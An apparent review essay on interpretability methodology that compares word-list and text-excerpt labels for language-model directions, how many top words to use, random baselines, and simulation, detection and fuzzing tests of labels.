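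The even spread of variance also makes it harder to compare models. When two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, a small change in the weights can rotate them within the plane they span, giving each a new word list. Tuning could therefore change many of a layer's labels while leaving its possible outputs almost the same.

### Ten words against five passages

The Mistral study compared word lists with text-excerpt explanations. Wu and colleagues explained each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features in three ways:

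- with the top 10 words from a vocabulary, chosen by the rule they derived from mutual information;
- with the five passages on which the feature was most active, each up to 10 tokens long (a method they call TopAct);
- with five such passages in which a program had masked the words that contributed little to the activation (N2G).

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, wrote a label for each set. In a separate conversation, the same model judged whether the words or passages represented the label well, answering "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". "Yes" and "Probably" counted as success. If the model answered "Cannot Tell" when asked for a label, that counted as "No".

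| Explanation | Features active on the validation text | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 67.39% | 66.98% |
| 5 passages (TopAct) | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| 5 masked passages (N2G) | 38.79% | 15.13% |

Word lists beat TopAct by about 8 points on active features and about 44 points on all features. Most of the larger gap comes from features that were never active in the 12-million-token validation set that supplied the passages. The passage methods had nothing to show for these features and scored zero on them. About 39% of the features must have been active, because dividing the overall rate by the rate on active features gives 39% for both TopAct and N2G. If TopAct had done as well on the inactive features as on the active ones, its overall rate would have been 59.16% and the gap on all features would also have been about 8 points.

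TopAct would have had passages for more features if the sample of text had been larger. The training set was about nine times as large, but Wu and colleagues did not use it because autoencoders tend to overfit the text they train on. This concern is reasonable, but they could have avoided the problem by using new text.

Word lists had a success rate of 67.39% on the 39% of features that were active and 66.98% on all features, which implies a rate of about 66.7% on the inactive 61%. So the word lists did practically as well on features that never activated in 12 million tokens of text as on the active ones.

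The high overall success rate, which Wu and colleagues see as an advantage of word lists, may depend very little on whether a feature means anything. This is suggested by the inactive features, whose word lists are no worse than those of active features. Some inactive features probably respond to rare topics that did not come up in the validation text. But with k = 20 active features per token, the text produced about 240 million activations, or more than 9,000 for each active feature on average. Many of the features with none are therefore likely to be dead, and their directions may mean nothing to the model.

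### Why the 8-point gap is uncertain

With about 25,000 active features, chance can't explain a gap of 8 points, but the comparison may not measure the quality of the explanations.

Ten separate words and five passages are different kinds of evidence. The masks also make N2G's passages hard to read. In one of the paper's examples, the masks leave little more than "Before that", "Prior to" and "Before" from three passages about earlier work. N2G's low score may be partly due to the difficulty of labelling such fragments.

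The prompts also differed. Wu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for passages because the word-list prompt gave poor results on them, which was fair to the passage methods. Two of the eight worked examples in the word-list prompt ended in "Cannot Tell", but none of the four in the passage prompt did. This might have made GPT-4o-mini more likely to label passages, in which case the gap understates the advantage of word lists.

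The two studies also differed in what they counted as a theme. Both word-list prompts contain the same list of initials and abbreviations, beginning B., M., e., R., C. The example answer for this list is a label for abbreviations and acronyms in the Vicuna study, but "Cannot Tell" in the Mistral study. Success rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even though both used word lists.

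The largest problem is the judge. It received the label and the words the label was based on, so it could check only whether they matched, not whether the label fitted the feature. The labeller and the judge were also the same model, so the judge would probably accept the associations the labeller had made.

The published examples show that the judge's standard was low. One list consists of commonly, impact, cater, widely, normally, gallery, judge, pros, independent and accurately. GPT-4o-mini labelled it "Art evaluation and critique" and gave the label the highest grade. Only "gallery" has much to do with art, and "judge" fits if the reader already has criticism in mind. Wu and colleagues also print a list labelled "Fashion evolution and personal growth", which contains outfit, leather and dress, but also Smith, museum, Chris and grew.

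Broad labels make success easier, because a labeller that can join two themes can successfully label a polysemantic list. All 24 published labels for word lists contain "and" or "or", compared with 10 of the 15 for TopAct. The prompt encourages this, since it calls for as much detail as possible and one of its example answers is "Perception of scents and precious objects". Labels for the passage methods are often narrow. For example, five passages about the impact of social media got the label "Impact of social media", which is uninteresting but easy to check.

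Wu and colleagues prefer broad topics because they want to use the explanations to steer the model. A narrow label may be less useful for steering, but the success rate doesn't measure this.

### Decomposing the output layer

Both studies take directions from inside the model and use the output embeddings only to score words. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, takes the directions from the output embeddings themselves. The method applies a singular value decomposition to the matrix W that has one output embedding per row:

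W = USVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in activation space, and the matching column of U gives every token a score. Since U = WVS⁻¹, the score is the inner product of the token's output embedding with the direction, divided by a constant. The scores therefore rank tokens in the same order as vocabulary projection. The calculation takes five lines of code and needs no sample text.

Miyashita applied the method to three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and read the top 20 tokens for the first 30 directions in each. Miyashita did not use a language model to label the lists and did not report a labelling rate. Some lists have an obvious theme, such as adverbs (ironically, obviously, inevitably) for one direction in Gemma and software terms (arguments, dependencies, errors) for one in GPT-OSS. Others are united by spelling or script. Gemma's most coherent lists consist of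 words with the long s, a letter that printers stopped using around 1800, and several of Qwen's consist of Korean characters with no common meaning.

Human readers can overinterpret lists too. The top words for another GPT-OSS direction include auditor, evangel, imperson, Avatar, vamp and sabot. Miyashita suggests that the direction encodes authority, legitimacy and their subversion. The list could be described more simply as words, or beginnings of words, for roles that people play.

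Miyashita measures a list's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the output embeddings of its top tokens. The average over 30 lists was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.14 for GPT-OSS. The score does not track meaning. The Korean lists score about 0.65, while a GPT-OSS list that Miyashita reads as nouns for categories and attributes scores 0.10.

Comparisons between models also need a baseline, because embeddings share a component that gives even unrelated tokens a positive cosine similarity. Gemma's high average could mean that its lists are more coherent, or only that all its embeddings are closer together. Comparing each score with that of 20 random tokens would show which.

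The paper's main safety claim is that several of Qwen's directions contain words that are ethically unsuitable for publication, and that these directions are present both before and after instruction tuning. Miyashita withholds the words, so readers cannot judge whether they form a theme. The word lists for these directions have coherence scores below 0.20 and mix unrelated subjects, so it is doubtful that the directions represent anything in particular.

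These directions describe how a model arranges its vocabulary, not what any of its layers add to an activation. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* instead gets its directions from the feed-forward weights, which it splits into pairs. One direction in each pair detects a pattern in the input, and the other is what the layer adds in response. The paper also measures how much each pair contributes to the model's predictions, so a researcher could leave out word lists for pairs that contribute almost nothing.

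### How often a meaningless list gets a label

A success rate of 67% is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds the success rate for meaningless lists. Neither of the Wu studies reports a control that measures this baseline. Three such controls would be useful, and each would test something different.

| Control | What a high success rate would show |
|---|---|
| Lists of words drawn from many unrelated lists | The labeller finds themes in almost anything |
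| Top words for random directions | Themes come from the way the vocabulary clusters, not from the choice of direction |
| The whole procedure on an untrained model | Success does not require the model to have learned anything |

Words with similar embeddings have similar scores on any direction, including a random one, so when one surname or month reaches the top of a list, others often do too. Some themes are therefore likely even when the direction means nothing.

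The nearest available figures come from the random vectors that Geva and colleagues included in their test with graduate students. The students found about 0.5 concepts per random vector, compared with more than one per real vector, so up to half of the random lists contained something an annotator accepted as a pattern. In WikiLM, none of these patterns concerned meaning or grammar, so they must all have concerned names.

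The students could count any pattern of four tokens, whereas GPT-3.5 was supposed to count only patterns that covered a majority. In GPT-2, the patterns covered on average about five of the 30 tokens in each random list. Even if they were all in half of the lists, they would cover only about ten tokens in each, so strict use of the majority rule would reject most of those lists. But GPT-3.5 did not always follow the rule, and a language model can use obscure facts to find connections that the students would miss.

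If every meaningful list gets a label, and a fraction f of the meaningless lists also get one, then a success rate of r means that a fraction (r − f)/(1 − f) of all the lists are meaningful. Nobody has measured f for either prompt, so the values of 20% and 50% below are only illustrations.

| Result | Reported rate | Meaningful if f = 20% | Meaningful if f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, first 30 components, layers 24 to 28 | 91.67% | 90% | 83% |
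| Vicuna, first 300 components, middle layers | About 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Mistral, word lists for active features | 67.39% | 59% | 35% |

The Vicuna study does put an upper limit on f. If GPT-3.5 labelled meaningless lists equally often in every layer, no group of lists could have a labelling rate below f. The rate in the middle layers was about 60%, so f was at most about 60%. Even if f were that high, at least 79% of the first 30 components in layers 24 to 28 would have a real theme. This is the strongest result from either experiment, although the theme may be a spelling pattern and GPT-3.5 may have given it the wrong name.

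The Mistral study doesn't provide this reassurance, because its rates for active and inactive features are almost identical. In the worst case, every inactive feature is meaningless, so f is about 67% and the result for active features is no better than chance. That is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The evidence on untrained models concerns automatic explanations in general. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found features the model learned or uses. They recommend routinely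 comparing results with random baselines and measuring how abstract features are.

One likely reason is that even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so a feature can respond reliably to a single word, such as "again". The label "the word 'again'" would then correctly describe the feature's activity without showing anything about what the model learned in training.

This explanation applies more to passages than to word lists. If a model's output embeddings are also random, the words that score highest on a direction would share a meaning only by chance, so almost any label about meaning would be a false positive. Running the Vicuna or Mistral prompt on such lists would estimate f directly. The lists could still contain spelling patterns if the researcher built word vectors from fragments, because words that share a fragment would have similar vectors even without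 training. In that case, the control would also measure how many labels like "Indonesian words" come from the vocabulary alone.

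## How many words to use

Wu and colleagues fixed K in advance in both of their labelling experiments, using 15 words for Vicuna and 10 for Mistral. A different K could have produced different labels. A list of three words, such as spaniel, poodle and terrier, fits "dog breeds", "pets" and "animals" equally well. More words can rule some of these out. But words further down the ranking are less connected to the direction, and a label that covers all of them may be as vague as "living things".

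### A narrow concept inside a broad one

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 animal words, 100 of them for dogs, and a direction represents either animals or dogs. Suppose also that the listed words are drawn at random from the concept. The chance that the next word is a particular dog word is then 1 in 100 if the direction represents dogs and 1 in 1,000 if it represents animals. Each dog word on the list therefore makes "dogs" ten times more likely relative to "animals", and five make it 100,000 times more likely. Even if a labeller starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of "animals", it should prefer "dogs" after four dog words.

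Real lists also contain stray words that don't belong to the concept. The table shows how much a word favours "dogs" on average (using the geometric mean) when the direction represents dogs and the labeller knows what share of the words are strays. In the middle column, strays come from anywhere in a vocabulary of 50,000 words. In the last column, they are random animal words, which is perhaps more realistic because near misses tend to rank highly.

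| Share of strays | Strays from the whole vocabulary | Strays from the animal words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A stray word such as "parliament" fits neither label, so it doesn't affect the odds between them, but "cat" is strong evidence against "dogs". If 20% of the words are strays drawn from the whole vocabulary, a single "cat" reduces the odds of "dogs" by a factor of about 200, enough to cancel the evidence from more than two dog words.

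All the figures in the table are above 1, so a labeller that allowed correctly for strays would still gain a little from each extra word. Longer lists hurt when the labeller tries to cover as many words as possible, because strays then push it towards the broader concept. The Vicuna prompt encourages this by requiring a concept that covers more than half of the words.

Requiring a label to fit more than half of the words also makes short lists easier to label by accident. Suppose a labeller can think of 100 themes, each of which fits a random tenth of the vocabulary. For a list of unrelated words, the expected number of themes that fit more than half of the list is 0.86 at K = 5, 0.015 at K = 10 and 0.003 at K = 15. The real difference is probably smaller, because words with similar embeddings tend to reach the top together. Still, a high labelling rate at small K is weak evidence that the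 labels are right.

### Ranked words are not random draws

The tenfold gain per word assumes that words are drawn at random, but a real list contains the highest-scoring words. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds on earlier work that found models represent a narrow concept as the sum of two vectors, one for the broader concept and one for whatever distinguishes the narrow one. Its autoencoder found nested features in Gemma 2-2B, including a feature for marriage with narrower ones for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

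In the dog example, let a be the vector for animals and d a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes dogs, both of length 1. Dog words have embeddings close to a + d, and other animal words close to a. On the direction a + d, dog words score about 2 and other animal words about 1, so all 100 dog words come before any other animal word. On the direction a, all animal words score about 1, and small differences decide the order. If dog words score slightly higher, they could fill the top of this list too.

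This possibility limits how much evidence the top of a list can provide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something unrelated to the concept puts dog words at the top of the list for "animals", and that otherwise the words are drawn at random. One dog word then favours "dogs" over "animals" by a factor of 5.3 and two by a factor of 9.2, but the factor cannot exceed 10 however many top-ranked words are dog words.

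The two directions are easier to tell apart further down the ranking. After rank 100, the dog direction has no dog words left, while the animal direction should have a mixture of animals both before and after rank 100. A list of 15 words stops long before this. Adding a few words from ranks 100 to 200 could be more useful than increasing K from 15 to 20, if the labeller knows which ranks the words come from.

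### Two lists at K = 5, 10 and 15

Two lists from Vicuna's last layer show the trade-off in practice. GPT-3.5 labelled the first one "decades". If the published order follows the scores, the list grows as follows:

- **First five:** 1960s, 1950s, 1940s, 1970s, 1980s
- **Next five:** 1930s, 1920s, 15-minute, 2016/679, 60-minute
- **Last five:** 1440p, 755-10145957, 1965, 1963, 1946

| Possible label | Fits at K = 5 | Fits at K = 10 | Fits at K = 15 |
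|---|---|---|---|
| Decades | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Dates from 1920 to 1989 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Strings that start with a digit | 5 | 10 | 15 |

At K = 5, all three labels fit every word, and "decades" is the obvious choice. At K = 10, the words that aren't decades include 2016/679, the number of the European Union's data protection regulation. At K = 15, "decades" covers fewer than half of the words, so GPT-3.5 didn't follow its instructions when it gave that label. The label is still reasonable, because the top seven words are all decades. A label that covered all 15 words would have to be something like "numbers".

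Few decades have names that people use often, so a list of 15 words for this concept was almost certain to include some that don't fit. The list may also represent something narrower than decades in general. It lacks "1990s", which a vocabulary drawn from chats with ChatGPT very likely contains, and its three single years all fall between 1940 and 1970. Looking up the scores of "1990s" and "1975" would help decide between the first two labels.

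GPT-3.5 labelled the second list "occupations/jobs":

- **First five:** compressor, vraag, destructor, juror, Surveyor
- **Next five:** kantor, tremor, effector, flavor, investor
- **Last five:** scissor, explorar, projector, escritor, lanjut

| Possible label | Fits at K = 5 | Fits at K = 10 | Fits at K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations or roles | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| People or things that do something | 4 | 6 | 8 |
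| Words ending in -or | 4 | 9 | 12 |

Five words are too few here. Compressor, destructor, juror and surveyor all name people or things that do something, and all end in -or, so meaning and spelling explain the list equally well. The next five words point to spelling, because tremor, flavor and kantor (Indonesian for "office") share only the ending. Extra words make the second list clearer but the first more confusing, so a single K is unlikely to suit every direction.

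The extra words didn't help GPT-3.5 either, which had all 15 and still produced the worst-fitting of the three labels. Increasing K can't correct a labeller's bias toward describing what the words mean rather than how they are spelled.

### The values researchers have used

Most researchers use a fixed K. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for example, lists the ten words that each feature promotes most and the ten it suppresses most. Its name refers to k, the varying number of active features, not to the length of the word lists.

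A search found no studies that vary K for directions in a language model and measure the effect on the labels, although an appendix somewhere may contain one. Researchers have tested other parts of the procedure. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares labels from four kinds of word list, made by scoring input or output embeddings against encoder or decoder vectors. The same set-up would work for comparing list lengths.

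The closest tests of K come from topic models. The table lists two, *The Sensitivity of Topic Coherence Evaluation to Topic Cardinality* (Lau and Baldwin, 2016) and *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* (2018), which compares topics across languages.

| Work | What the words describe | K | Comparison of different K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Feed-forward weight vectors | 30 | None found |
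| Wu and colleagues, Vicuna | Principal components | 15 | None found |
| Wu and colleagues, Vicuna | Neurons in attention heads | 100 | None found |
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral | Sparse autoencoder features | 10 | None found |
| *AdaptiveK* | Sparse autoencoder features | 10 from each end | None found |
| Miyashita | Directions in the output embeddings | 20 | None found |
| Specht and colleagues | Clusters of activations | Up to 20, plus 10 predicted next tokens and 4 sentences | None found |
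| Lau and Baldwin | Topics | 5, 10, 15, 20 | Yes |
| *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* | Topics | 10 to 50, in steps of 10 | Yes |

### What topic models show

Lau and Baldwin studied K after noticing that adding one word to a topic could greatly change how well a program found the intruder. They trained 300 topics on Wikipedia articles and 300 on *New York Times* articles, then asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the coherence of each topic's top 5, 10, 15 and 20 words from 1 to 3. Each list received about nine ratings. They used ratings instead of the word intrusion test because people found that test unreasonably difficult with as many as 20 words.

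They compared the ratings with two automatic measures: how accurately a program finds the intruder word, and NPMI, which measures how much more often pairs of top words occur together than expected by chance. The table gives each measure's correlation with the human ratings when the word statistics come from news text for Wikipedia topics and from Wikipedia for news topics.

| K | Mean rating, Wikipedia | Mean rating, news | Intruder program, Wikipedia | Intruder program, news | NPMI, Wikipedia | NPMI, news |
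|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.42 | 2.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 2.35 | 2.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 2.29 | 2.39 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Averaged over all four | – | – | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Longer lists got lower ratings, but the drop from 5 to 20 words was only 0.13 points for Wikipedia and 0.10 for news. Ratings varied much more between topics, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Ratings of the same topics at different list lengths were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.88). Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise between raters, but it is hard to say how much because nobody rated the same list length twice with separate groups of workers.

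Some topics' scores changed more than the averages did. Several topics that scored a perfect 3 with five words scored lower with more. The "decades" list would probably do the same.

Lau and Baldwin conclude that a small K is better if researchers use only one value. Their results for the intruder program support this, but NPMI on news topics did best at 10 and 15 words, so the best K depends on the coherence measure. In *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics*, a version of NPMI fell as topics grew from 10 to 50 words, while a measure based on translation pairs in a dictionary stayed level or rose. The paper counts this against the dictionary measure, on the assumption that coherence should fall as less relevant words are added.

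Neither study can show which K is best for labelling, because raters judged whether the words belonged together. A shorter list passes that test more easily, and a one-word list always passes, even if nobody could tell from it which of several labels was right. Also, topic models rank words by probability, which favours common words, whereas a direction's top words can be rare ones that a labeller may not know.

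### Is it better to average over several K?

Lau and Baldwin mainly recommend measuring coherence at several values of K and averaging the results. For the intruder program, the average did about as well as K = 5 alone. For NPMI, it did better than any single K, by 0.04 on Wikipedia and 0.03 on news.

However, they averaged the human ratings as well as the automatic scores. The averaged ratings come from about 36 judgements per topic instead of nine, which makes them more reliable whatever the list lengths. If the ratings at two lengths have an average correlation of r, averaging four of them should multiply their correlation with an automatic score by about

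√(4 / (1 + 3r)).

The average r was 0.827 for Wikipedia and 0.850 for news, which gives factors of 1.07 and 1.06. These factors would raise the best single results from 0.59 to 0.63 and from 0.68 to 0.72. The reported averages are 0.63 and 0.71, so better ratings could explain the whole gain. This is a rough estimate, but it means the study doesn't establish a separate benefit from mixing list lengths.

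### Top passages and typical passages

Text-excerpt explanations involve a similar choice. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) showed their labeller 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. When all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the labels were often concise and specific but failed to describe the feature's weaker activations. Taking excerpts from each tenth of the activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to be meaningful.

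This comparison is about where in the ranking the excerpts come from, so it is only indirect evidence about K. It does suggest that labelling from passages also involves a choice between narrow and broad labels. A list of 15 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 covers only the very top of the ranking, so labels based on it are more likely to be too narrow for the direction as a whole, at least when the labeller doesn't try to cover strays.

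### Effective K

Variants of the same string tend to reach the top together, so the number of separate pieces of evidence in a list, its effective K, can be smaller than the number of words. If the top five tokens are Ba, ba, Ba, Ba and Ba, which differ only in capitalisation or spacing, K is 5 but the effective K is closer to 1.

Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem. If the K answers in a survey have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth about

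K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent answers. With r = 0.9, five words are worth 1.1. With r = 0.2, 15 words are worth 3.9, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 5. A long list can therefore carry much less information than its length suggests.

The relevant correlation r is the tendency of words to appear together whatever the direction represents, which a researcher could estimate from the lists of many random directions. Using the similarity between word embeddings instead would be a mistake, because the words on a good list are similar through the concept they share, and the formula would penalise them for it. Counting word families is simpler than estimating r. One list from Vicuna's first layer has 15 words, including advocate, advocating, advocated, moderate, moderating, participate and participating, but only 11 families. GPT-3.5 described the list as verbs, which is true of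 11 of the 15 words but only 7 of the 11 families.

Passages can be even more repetitive. In one example from Wu and colleagues, all five masked passages for a feature are the string CSV in upper or lower case. In another, four are the fragment "Final Fant" and the fifth is "Metal Gear". That feature is labeled "Video game titles", but without the fifth passage the natural label would have been "Final Fantasy".

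Wu and colleagues compare 10 words with five passages, which is not the same as comparing 10 pieces of evidence with five. Their word lists usually contain more distinct items, and this may explain some of the advantage they report.

### Alternatives to a fixed K

Merging the variants of a word, including plurals and verb endings, is easy and usually sensible. But repeated forms can be informative. For example, five versions of "Ba" suggest that the direction represents a string of letters, regardless of capitalisation. Printing "Ba (5 forms)" would save space and still show the repetition.

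Instead of fixing K, a researcher can set a score threshold and keep every word that scores more than a certain number of standard deviations above the vocabulary average. If 50,000 scores follow a bell curve, about 67 will exceed three standard deviations by chance, but only about 1.6 will exceed four. A threshold of four would leave most meaningless directions with almost no words, whereas a fixed K always gives a full list. Real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve, so setting the threshold from the scores on random directions would be safer.

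Wu and colleagues used something like a threshold in the Vicuna study to find related words in attention heads. They took the top 100 words for each neuron in a pair, which gave 10,000 possible word pairs. They kept a pair only if the similarity of its words, according to a separate set of embeddings, was at least 1.96 standard deviations above average. That is strict for a single comparison, but with 10,000 pairs, up to 250 unrelated ones would pass by chance if the similarities follow a bell curve. They then kept the most frequent pairs in each head, and found that many made sense individually but did not add up to a clear concept.

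**Cutting at a gap.** If seven words score around 5 and the eighth scores 3, the list could end after the seventh. This might work well for "decades", although Wu and colleagues don't publish the scores. But gaps are naturally larger near the top. If high scores become rarer at an exponential rate, the average gap after rank i is proportional to 1/i, so the gap after the first word is about seven times as large as the gap after the seventh. Cutting at the largest gap would therefore often leave only one or two words. Multiplying each gap by its rank corrects for this, but there is still no clear place to cut when the scores fall gradually.

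**Removing strays.** *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) evaluates topic models by asking a language model which words in a list are inconsistent with the others. A researcher could use a similar prompt to remove stray words from a list before labelling it. This would probably help with "decades", but it is risky in general. If the model interpreted the second Vicuna list as occupations, it would remove "tremor" and "flavor", the words that best show that interpretation is wrong. It could also remove the words for a polysemantic direction's second concept.

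A labeller can describe the same direction at K = 5, 10 and 20. The labels can't be averaged like ratings, but they can be compared. If the labeller gives the same label each time, the choice of K made little difference. If the labels broaden from "decades" to "dates" to "numbers", the three together give more information about the direction than any one of them. Unrelated labels suggest that the direction is polysemantic or that the labeller is guessing.

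Until someone tests these methods on directions, the most sensible choice seems to be to label a short and a long list separately and merge duplicates. This takes little effort, and the researcher does not have to decide in advance which words are strays.

### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would vary only K, for example using lists of 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 words with the same labeller and prompt. The directions should include principal components and active sparse autoencoder features, because the best K may differ between them. Testing random directions would show how much of any success at small K comes from themes that appear in the lists by chance.

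Scoring the labels is the hard part, because a judge that sees the listed words would favour short lists, which are easier to cover. The researcher can avoid this by splitting the vocabulary at random into two halves, keeping word families together, and building every list from the first half. The judge then sees only the label and some words from the second half, and has to say which of them rank at the top for the direction and which rank between 200 and 1,000. The test words are the same for every K, and the lower-ranked ones make it hard for a vague label such as "numbers" to score well.

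Some directions should also represent a concept known in advance. A researcher can make a direction for dogs by averaging the output embeddings of many dog words and subtracting the average for the whole vocabulary. Labelling a second direction, made the same way from animal words, would show at which K the labeller starts to confuse the two concepts.

The test should include several labels per list, because a language model can give the same list different labels on different runs. Four labels at one K can serve as a control for one label at each of four values of K. Unlike Lau and Baldwin's experiment, this would separate the benefit of using several list lengths from the benefit of generating more labels.

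About 600 directions of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two values of K four times out of five, if changing K alters the result for a fifth of the directions. Four labels per direction at each of seven values of K comes to 16,800 labels for each kind. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200 with their set-up, and their prompts are longer than most word lists, so the labels would cost less than $4 for each kind of direction, before the cost of judging them.

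## Do the labels predict when a direction is active?

If a feature's label is "medical abbreviations" and the label is right, the feature should be active on passages that contain them and inactive on other text. Researchers can check this on passages the labeller never saw, which is a stricter test than asking a judge whether a label matches the words it came from. But nearly all the labels tested this way come from text excerpts, so the results are better evidence about the directions than about word lists.

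### Simulating activations

The standard test is called simulation, and Bills and colleagues introduced it for neurons in 2023. One language model writes a label for a neuron, and another uses that label to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Simulation can expose a label that is too narrow. For example, GPT-4 labelled a feature from the small model Pythia-70M as responding to the dollar sign. In a passage that lists the prices £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99, the feature's activations are 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and 0 on the other 11 tokens. A simulator that predicted activity only on the dollar sign would score 0.55 on this passage. Given the label "currency symbols", it would predict equal activity on all three signs and score 0.98.

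Simulation is worse at exposing a label that is too broad. It takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few passages where the feature is most active and a few others, often ones where it is active at least somewhere. The score therefore leaves out a broad label's false positives in the rest of the corpus. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the later work on automatic labelling, describes the method as biased towards recall, the share of activating text that a label identifies.

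Mixing the strongest passages with random ones can also inflate the score. Suppose a direction's activations are 4, 6, 4, 6 in a passage full of numbers and 0, 1, 0, 1 in a random passage. A simulator given the label "numbers" predicts 5 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second. The correlation across both passages is 0.94, although the label explains none of the variation within either one.

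### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues instead test a label by using it to classify passages. In detection, a judge uses the label to decide which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the label. Each feature gets 100 passages that activate it, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 that don't. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. With Llama 70B as the judge, detection costs an estimated $588 for 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

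A broad label can do well on detection even though the test includes inactive passages. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that "don't" precedes "stop" in 60 of the 100 activating passages and "won't" does in the other 40. Suppose also that one in 100 inactive passages contains "stop" in another context, and that the feature is active in one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text. A label's precision is the share of passages matching it that activate the feature.

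| Label | Recall | Precision in the test | Accuracy in the test | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 100% | 99% | 99.5% | 1% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The broad label's accuracy is within half a point of the correct label's, even though 99% of the passages it picks out in ordinary text don't activate the feature. Randomly chosen inactive passages rarely contain "stop", so they can't show that the context matters. If half of them contained it, the broad label's accuracy would drop to 75%. Paulo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest taking harder inactive passages from features with similar directions. They cite work in which many labels could not distinguish a feature from its near neighbours.

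*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. A neuron had to be active on all text that referred to the labelled concept and on no other text. Even the labels that GPT-4 rated with the highest confidence had high error rates.

A label's score also depends on the test, so fuzzing, detection and simulation are not interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but almost any passage contains such a verb. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because it didn't specify which part of the address mattered. Across 81 labels, human ratings had a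 rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

### Comparing kinds of direction

We can compare several kinds of direction by using the same labeller and judge for each. Paulo and colleagues did this for autoencoder features and neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token, because neurons are otherwise active far too often for a fair comparison. The table gives median scores.

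| Directions | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Features with randomly chosen labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

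Llama's neurons did no better than an autoencoder with random weights, while trained features did much better than both. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored about the same as Llama 70B's, so the labeller probably isn't what limits the scores. The advantage of larger dictionaries is less certain, because a larger dictionary tends to have narrower features, whose passages are easier to tell apart from random text even with an imprecise label.

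The evidence on principal and independent components is older and weaker. In a preliminary 2023 experiment, researchers ran simulation on 40 to 150 directions of each kind in Pythia-70M. In a feed-forward layer, directions from sparse coding scored higher than neurons and random directions, while principal and independent components scored no better than neurons overall. Roughly the first 30 of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but later ones were not noticeably better than neurons. The first 30 components also had the highest labelling rate in the Vicuna labelling study, although those components came from the weights.

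In the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds, sparse directions did no better than individual coordinates when the researchers scored the strongest and random passages together, but did better on both groups when they scored each separately. Some coordinates stayed high throughout passages made up mostly of numbers, so a label such as "numeric values" could get a high combined score in the way described above.

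Part of the advantage of sparse features comes from their threshold. Removing the learned offset that keeps a feature inactive on weak matches made its label almost useless for predicting activity in random passages. A threshold of similar size didn't noticeably help random directions. A word list is the same with or without the threshold, so even a perfect list can't show how strong a match must be to activate the feature.

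### Strong and weak activations

The main objection to labels based on top-ranked evidence is that a direction may do something different at moderate activation. Its strongest examples can share a clear theme that is missing from most of the examples that activate it. This problem is known as the interpretability illusion.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a corpus. On 50 of them, all medical abbreviations, its strength is 10. On the remaining 950, all other strings of capitals, its strength is 2. The 40 passages with the strongest activations are all medical, so the labeller writes "medical abbreviations", which describes only 5% of the tokens that activate the feature. A test that uses only the strongest passages will confirm the label.

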